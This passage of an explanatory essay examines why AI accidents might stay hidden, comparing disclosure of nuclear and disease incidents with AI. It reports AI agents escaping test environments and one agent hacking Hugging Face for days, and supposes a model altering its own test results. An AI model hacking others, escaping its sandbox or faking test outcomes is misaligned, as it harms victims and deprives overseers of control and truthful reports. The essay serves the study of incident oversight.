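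Official lists also miss events because they usually require visible harm. The most widely used free disaster database, EM-DAT, includes an event if it killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or an appeal for international help. In Development points out that a government can therefore keep an event out by admitting to only nine deaths. For Colombia, EM-DAT recorded 97 disasters between 1971 and 2002, while a database with no such threshold recorded more than 19,000. Most of those were small, but together they did around seven times as much economic damage as one of the country's deadliest volcanic eruptions. A list of AI accidents that required victims would omit almost every near miss.

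Archives that open on a schedule are a better sample, since officials release the dull files along with the sensational ones. These archives don't yet cover recent events, though.

### How long is too long for AI?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. It has found that this length doubles every few months. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the length grows tenfold in a year:

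2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

An accident kept secret for six months, as the false report about the Chinese ship may have been, would then involve models that could handle tasks about a third as long as current models can. After three years the difference would be a thousandfold. Extending the trend over the 13 years Russia took to admit the Sverdlovsk leak would be unjustified, but the models involved would certainly be obsolete by then. Under the 3 percent assumption, only three in a hundred hidden accidents would be public after the first year.

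An old warning can still be useful if the fault persists. The Soviet Union was still running the same kind of reactor 11 years after the Leningrad accident, so the lesson would have been useful at any time before April 1986. AI developers may also keep a flawed training method through several generations of models. METR also measures what models can do rather than how dangerous they are. But each new generation gives the same flaw more chance to do damage, so a delay that was tolerable for reactors could be far too long for AI.

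### No plume and no patients

Most of the quick disclosures in the table began with something physical. Dust set off a detector in Sweden, a photographer developed spots, and a private company grew bacteria that should have been dead. An AI model that alters its own test results changes computer files, and nobody outside the building has any reason to notice. Satellites can photograph a data center and help analysts estimate how much electricity it uses, but they can't show whether the models inside are working as intended. Outsiders have no equivalent of night-light or excess-death data for checking an official account of AI misbehavior.

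Computer evidence is also easy to destroy. In Sverdlovsk, two pathologists kept tissue samples that the KGB missed, but an administrator might delete every copy of a log in seconds. If the log survives, investigators may have a nearly complete record. They can also run the same model again to see whether it repeats the behavior, which nobody could do with Chernobyl's reactor. A secret AI project could therefore understand its accidents unusually well while outsiders knew nothing about them.

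AI accidents are much easier to detect when a system attacks somebody. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in an attack that lasted for days. People familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said OpenAI noticed only well after the danger was over and somebody had alerted the FBI. Moon's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed.

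OpenAI published its own detailed account on 26 August, by which time it was calling the incident a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). The account showed earlier signs of trouble. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks before the breach, the company had missed or failed to act on several indications that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments.

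While the trouble stayed on OpenAI's own computers, the company overlooked it or let it pass, and no outsider knew. Once there was a victim with its own security staff and no reason to keep quiet, the incident became public within weeks. Similarly, in Birmingham there was no formal inquiry into the source of the 1966 outbreak until after Janet Parker fell ill 12 years later. OpenAI also chose to publish far more than Hugging Face could have discovered itself. A government-run project might not be free to do that.

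An organization broken into by a secret project's AI agent would be in a weaker position. Its engineers could detect the break-in but might blame a foreign spy or an ordinary criminal, and the government responsible could leave that mistake uncorrected.

### Rivals and former employees

Different developers may also run into the same fault, since they train their models in broadly similar ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported escapes by their own models within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. If one developer hides a fault, another may well find and report it, and outsiders can look for it in open-weight models. The public would then learn of the danger even if the first accident stayed secret.

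This works only if somebody is willing to talk. Commercial AI developers have a reason to keep quiet about faults they share, as American officials had with waste tanks after Kyshtym, but there are several developers, and only one needs to publish for a shared fault to become known.

People who change jobs also carry knowledge with them. An engineer who has watched a training run go wrong at one company will probably remember it at the next, and may say so when a colleague proposes the same method, though confidentiality agreements limit what the engineer can say. The closed city at Mayak had no such turnover. A government-run AI project would have less turnover than companies do, and its former employees would be bound by secrecy for life.

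### Are nuclear comparisons misleading?

Much of this history is nuclear, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Officials now often use these analogies. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2."

Gibbons agrees that it is right to worry about leaving so much to one person in both cases, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people. But a nuclear launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while the harm from a released AI model comes later, when people with access to it use it maliciously on a large scale.

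That difference also affects secrecy. A company that releases a model to the public gives millions of people a chance to discover its faults, which no weapons program ever did. Accidents with such a model are therefore unlikely to stay hidden for as long as the Kyshtym accident did. The nuclear comparison is much stronger for a model that a government builds in secret and keeps for its own use, because only the cleared staff who worked with it could report a fault.
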